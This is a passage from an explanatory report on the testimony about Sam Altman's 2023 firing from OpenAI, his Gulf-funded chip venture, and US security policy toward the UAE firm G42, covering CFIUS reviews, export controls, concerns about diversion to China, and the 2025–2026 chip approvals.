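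Toner's account was more open-ended. In video testimony, she said that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", and that the pattern involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The fundraising could have been a minor example of this pattern, but she did not name it in the testimony the article reported. McCauley used the phrase "toxic culture of lying" in her recorded testimony, according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026).

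Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos". But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little explanation beyond his supposed lack of candour, Quartz reported. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" but denied trying to deceive anyone, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

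At the trial, former director Shivon Zilis said she had been concerned about a possible OpenAI deal with Helion, a fusion energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis had left the board before the firing, works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her concern is not direct evidence of why the remaining directors acted.

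Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman has a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Cerebras had worked with G42, but it is a different company from Tigris, and the lawyers were attacking Altman's credibility, not explaining the firing. In the testimony these reporters described, no witness connected the firing to the chip fundraising, the Gulf or G42. The reporters could have left out a passing mention, but Musk's lawyers were looking for conflicts of interest to use against Altman, and a director's complaint about billions from the Gulf would have been obvious evidence to put before the jury.

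On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not resolve why the board had fired Altman. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

### Conflicts of interest and foreign money

A director could have objected to Tigris because Altman would be running OpenAI while using its name to finance a company that hoped to supply it. That conflict of interest would exist even if every investor were American. A director could also have objected because a foreign government might gain influence over important technology, or access to it.

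Bloomberg's anonymous source described only the conflict of interest. The complaint covered all of "the new businesses", including the consumer device, for which Altman was courting SoftBank, a Japanese company. The reported objections were to the use of OpenAI's name and to how the companies would be governed. Neither objection depends on where the money came from. The directors' later complaints about the Startup Fund were similar.

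The link to the UAE is weaker still. Bloomberg's first report mentions Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds without naming a country. The second names Mubadala, but not G42 or Sheikh Tahnoon. A longer version in the South China Morning Post, *Before OpenAI ousting, CEO Altman tried to raise billions*, cites Philip Ludvigson, a former US Treasury official, on foreign money. He said American regulators had "historically" focused more on China than on the Middle East. Bloomberg did not attribute any concern about foreign money to OpenAI's directors.

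The New York Times published its main report on G42's links to China on 27 November, ten days after the firing. The directors could have known about those links earlier, since Toner worked at a research centre that studies technology and national security, and OpenAI had announced its partnership with G42 in October. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever did not mention the UAE in their reported testimony, so the claim that the board fired Altman over Emirati money has no direct support. A single anonymous source said that his chip fundraising troubled some directors as a conflict of interest, but no director has publicly confirmed this.

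## Whether Emirati money and G42 were a risk to US security

Officials in Washington objected to the source of Altman's money. Their main fear was that American technology would reach China through G42 or other Gulf organisations. OpenAI's directors have not publicly objected to the source of the money.

In February 2024 people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Altman had met Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and had told some investors that he could not go ahead with the chip venture without Washington's approval. In Bloomberg's report, which TechCentral republished, OpenAI said it would keep the government informed "given the importance to national priorities". The administration already knew of OpenAI's contacts with Abu Dhabi. The White House had arranged meetings in June 2023 between Sheikh Tahnoon and executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Phenomenal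 World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), an essay critical of Silicon Valley's ties to the region.

### How Washington could have blocked or shaped the chip plan

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can block or impose conditions on foreign investments in US businesses on security grounds. It can also review some investments that don't give the foreign investor control, as the business news service Enterprise noted, so even a minority Emirati stake in an American chip company could have led to a review.

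CFIUS had already forced a Gulf investor out of Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up that Altman backed and that was designing AI chips inspired by the brain. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor when Rain raised $25 million in 2022. CFIUS later told the fund to undo the deal, and it sold its shares, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The case is a close precedent because it also involved Altman, AI chips and Gulf state money. However, CFIUS would not discuss it, so its reasons are unknown and may have been specific to Aramco.

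Export controls could have stopped a chip factory or data centre even if CFIUS had accepted the investors. In October 2023, the month of the G42 agreement, the Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced chips to much of the Middle East. Officials were concerned that Chinese companies could obtain the chips through Saudi Arabia or the UAE, or use them remotely through cloud services. Bloomberg reported that certain chipmaking equipment for those countries would also need a licence. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a narrower equipment rule that covered China, Macau and 21 countries under a US arms embargo. The UAE was in two other restricted groups. An Emirati data centre would have needed licences for its AI chips, but the new rule may not have covered the equipment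 for an Emirati chip factory.

The Commerce Department could also have put G42 on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US technology only with a licence. This would have made G42 a difficult partner for the chip venture and could have disrupted G42's business with American suppliers.

Antitrust law was probably a smaller obstacle. It bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two companies that compete directly, and Altman was considering a chip company separate from OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that regulators might object to his involvement if the new company made chips only for OpenAI. But a chip supplier does not normally compete with its customer unless the customer also designs chips, as OpenAI later did. Altman could also have avoided the problem by taking no post at the new company.

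### The case for restricting G42

On 27 November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had been examining G42. The Decoder summarised the account in *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. Officials feared that G42 could pass advanced technology to Chinese companies such as Huawei, a telecoms company under US sanctions that had helped build G42's infrastructure. Two officials said intelligence reports had also warned that the genetic data of millions of Americans and others could reach the Chinese government through G42's Chinese partners. The CIA had written a classified profile of Peng Xiao, but the profile's conclusions are not public. American officials had also raised the possibility of sanctions on G42. The Times account includes no confirmed transfer of American technology.

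In a letter of 3 January 2024, Representative Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Raimondo to examine whether G42 and 13 affiliates belonged on the Entity List. He gave her until 2 February to explain any decision not to list any of them. Gallagher alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. He cited G42's ties to Huawei, to the Chinese genetics group BGI and to DarkMatter, an Emirati spyware developer. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as companies whose dealings with G42 exposed them to Chinese theft of their intellectual property.

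Gallagher relied partly on documents that the letter does not reproduce and partly on press reports, including the New York Times article, so the letter is not fully independent confirmation of the newspaper's reporting.

G42 denied putting American technology at risk. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told the New York Times that the company's operations "remain in full compliance" with regulations and that it was working with Microsoft to replace a supplier whose equipment included Chinese hardware. According to Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, Xiao said that G42 kept American partners' data safe. But he conceded that G42 no longer had "that type of control" once data or models reached its customers. This mattered because G42 had just agreed to build OpenAI's models into its customers' systems. The models were to run in Microsoft's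 data centres, which reduced the risk to OpenAI because customers would not need copies of them.

### Cooperation on conditions

In December 2023 G42 said it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. Xiao told the Financial Times that the company had to choose between American and Chinese partners (Confino, 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data centre equipment.

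The Biden administration prevented Microsoft from investing in G42 until G42 had made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). FDD is a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. The two companies said that a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the partnership and committed both companies to secure and responsible use of AI.

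The case for this approach is that it gives the US government something to withhold if G42 breaks its commitments. An outright ban would stop G42 from getting American technology legally, but it would also end the access American companies and officials could use to monitor G42.

### The UAE as a strategic partner

The Trump administration presented sales to G42 as a benefit to the United States. On 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department argued in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that the approval would promote "continued American AI dominance". G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department promised to monitor. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the decision a milestone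 in a "trusted and enduring partnership" (The National, 2025, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*).

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department went further and let the UAE government and a group of approved companies receive AI chips in the country without individual licences. The group includes G42, its subsidiary Core42 and OpenAI, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Core42, whose chief executive is now Al Kaissi, argued that the change would strengthen AI security, as Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. OpenAI has also presented Stargate UAE, which it coordinated with the US government, as compatible with American interests.

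While Altman was seeking trillions for fabs, Jimmy Goodrich of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed an alternative in *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*. OpenAI, SoftBank and other AI companies would join chipmakers, private investors and the US government in one very large American chip factory venture. Because the AI companies would be both investors and customers, the chipmakers could be more confident of selling what they made. TSMC was already using a similar model in Germany and Japan. Goodrich also wanted federal money for AI data centres.

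Goodrich accepted that American companies should compete in the Gulf under suitable safeguards. His plan would have avoided the security problems of a fab there, but it would have needed other investors to replace the Gulf money.

### What became of G42's Chinese ties

G42 gave up some of its Chinese business, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, may have kept influence over part of it. In 2023 the company owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Phenomenal World reports that Lunate received the ByteDance shares and describes the firm as Sheikh Tahnoon's.

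The transfer does not mean that G42's promises about Huawei were false. Huawei equipment inside a data centre might give China access to American chips, but ByteDance shares would not. The same essay reports that G42 agreed to remove Huawei chips from its AI data centres, while the UAE continued to work with China on 5G, drones and military technology. G42's break with China therefore did not extend to the Emirati state as a whole, and Sheikh Tahnoon has senior roles in both the company and the state.

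In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation. The newspaper said US agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources said this included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

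FDD called G42's involvement unconfirmed, even though it recommended that the administration consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE over the report. If the intelligence was right, the transfer happened before G42 promised to leave its Chinese suppliers, so it is not evidence that the company broke that promise, but it would be a strong reason to verify G42's assurances instead of trusting them.

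### Whether safeguards can stop diversion

Smugglers can ship chips to China, or Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad. Inspectors can count the chips in a known building, but they may find it much harder to establish who is using them, especially if a customer uses an intermediary to hide its identity.

Goodrich considered remote access the larger concern. He pointed to a Saudi university that had advertised its supercomputers in China. He also cited an Abu Dhabi research institute that had discussed AI collaboration with Chinese government researchers and bought thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. Neither institution was part of G42, and he gave no example of Chinese customers using G42's computers.

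American policy towards G42 changed quickly. A preliminary plan in May 2025 proposed letting the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. The first licences that autumn reportedly included none for G42, but the company had its own authorisation by November and no longer needed individual licences by July 2026.

That exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it or the two Emirati companies "become US companies", a phrase the rule does not define, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Within a week of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A sale could help G42 meet that condition, but it is unclear how much American ownership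 would be enough.

The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. Data centres now need a licence for the chips if they use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule probably covers G42, because G42's July exemption does not override restrictions on how buyers use the chips and for whom. The department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. This suggests the earlier general rules left a gap, although the conditions on G42's own licences may have covered it.

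### Owning a stake and hosting the hardware

An Emirati investor in OpenAI might seek influence or confidential information, but shares alone would not give it chips or a copy of a model. A company that hosts a data centre has physical access to the equipment, and its government could seize the site in a crisis. CFIUS mainly reviews investments in American businesses, while export controls restrict where technology can go. A fab in the UAE with Emirati owners and American technology would have raised concerns about both the investment and the location of the technology.

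OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Stargate UAE cluster, which should limit G42's control over who uses it, but G42 will still host the hardware. Physical security and supervision therefore matter more for this arrangement than for MGX's shares in OpenAI.

The American regulator CFIUS cleared G42's investment in the chip company Cerebras in March 2025. Under the previous administration, it had ordered the Saudi fund out of another chip company, Rain AI. The difference may reflect the terms of the two investments or a change in policy.

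### Whether refusal would push the UAE towards China

Supporters of chip sales argue that the UAE would turn to China if the United States refused to sell. Confino wrote that American reluctance had already forced the UAE to deepen its Chinese ties to get the technology it wanted. But Xiao said in 2023 that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain", which suggests that G42 had a strong reason to stay with American suppliers. American officials used their leverage. Raimondo reportedly warned senior Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out".

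The pressure worked while G42 could still expect American chips and investment in return for complying. Neither a permanent ban nor unconditional access would have given it that reason to comply. The events of 2023 and 2024 therefore support conditional cooperation better than either alternative, though they cannot show how long the UAE will keep its commitments. After the November 2025 authorisation, a former senior US official told Middle East Eye, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US."

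### Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial

Sheikh Tahnoon also acquired a financial tie to the family of the president whose administration approved the chip sales. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 paper by Senate Banking Democrats, draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation to allege that an entity associated with him bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The price was $500 million, of which at least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. Peng Xiao joined the company's board.

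MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Democrats list ten policy steps that followed the original purchase and benefited the UAE, including the Cerebras clearance and the 35,000-chip authorisation. They argue that these steps raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

The White House has denied that Trump has conflicts of interest, saying that his children manage the trust that holds his assets. The paper omits this response and does not prove that the investment caused the decisions, some of which American technology companies also wanted. It also overstates at least one piece of evidence by describing the technology in the missile report as American, although the Financial Times headline it cites describes the technology as Emirati.

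The stake makes the administration's approvals weaker evidence that G42 is safe, because the president's family had received money from an investor linked to G42's chairman. It has no direct bearing on whether G42 would pass chips to China. The dispute continued in July 2026, when the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" chip licences for MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the banking committee's senior Democrat, called for the commerce secretary to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

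### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 strengthened the political case for treating the UAE as a partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the July upgrade by citing Emirati support for American interests, including in the campaign against Iran, and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. Freifeld reported that the upgrade put the UAE in a favoured group with NATO members and other allies, and that it is the only country in the group outside the international export control regimes.

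The war also weakened the practical case for putting computers in the Gulf. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and safeguards against Chinese access do not protect against missiles. American sites do not face the same threat, which supports Goodrich's preference for building in the United States. OpenAI could move some inference elsewhere if a Gulf site failed, but Emirati government services that must run inside the country would be harder to move.

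Iran's Revolutionary Guards acquired Chinese military-grade satellite equipment through a UAE-based company in late 2025, according to leaked contracts and shipping records described in the Financial Times' *Iran’s Guards used UAE company to buy military satellite equipment*. The excerpted records don't concern G42 or American chips. But the branch of the Guards that bought the equipment later fired missiles at the UAE, so even a hostile relationship with Abu Dhabi had not stopped it from obtaining sensitive technology through an Emirati company.
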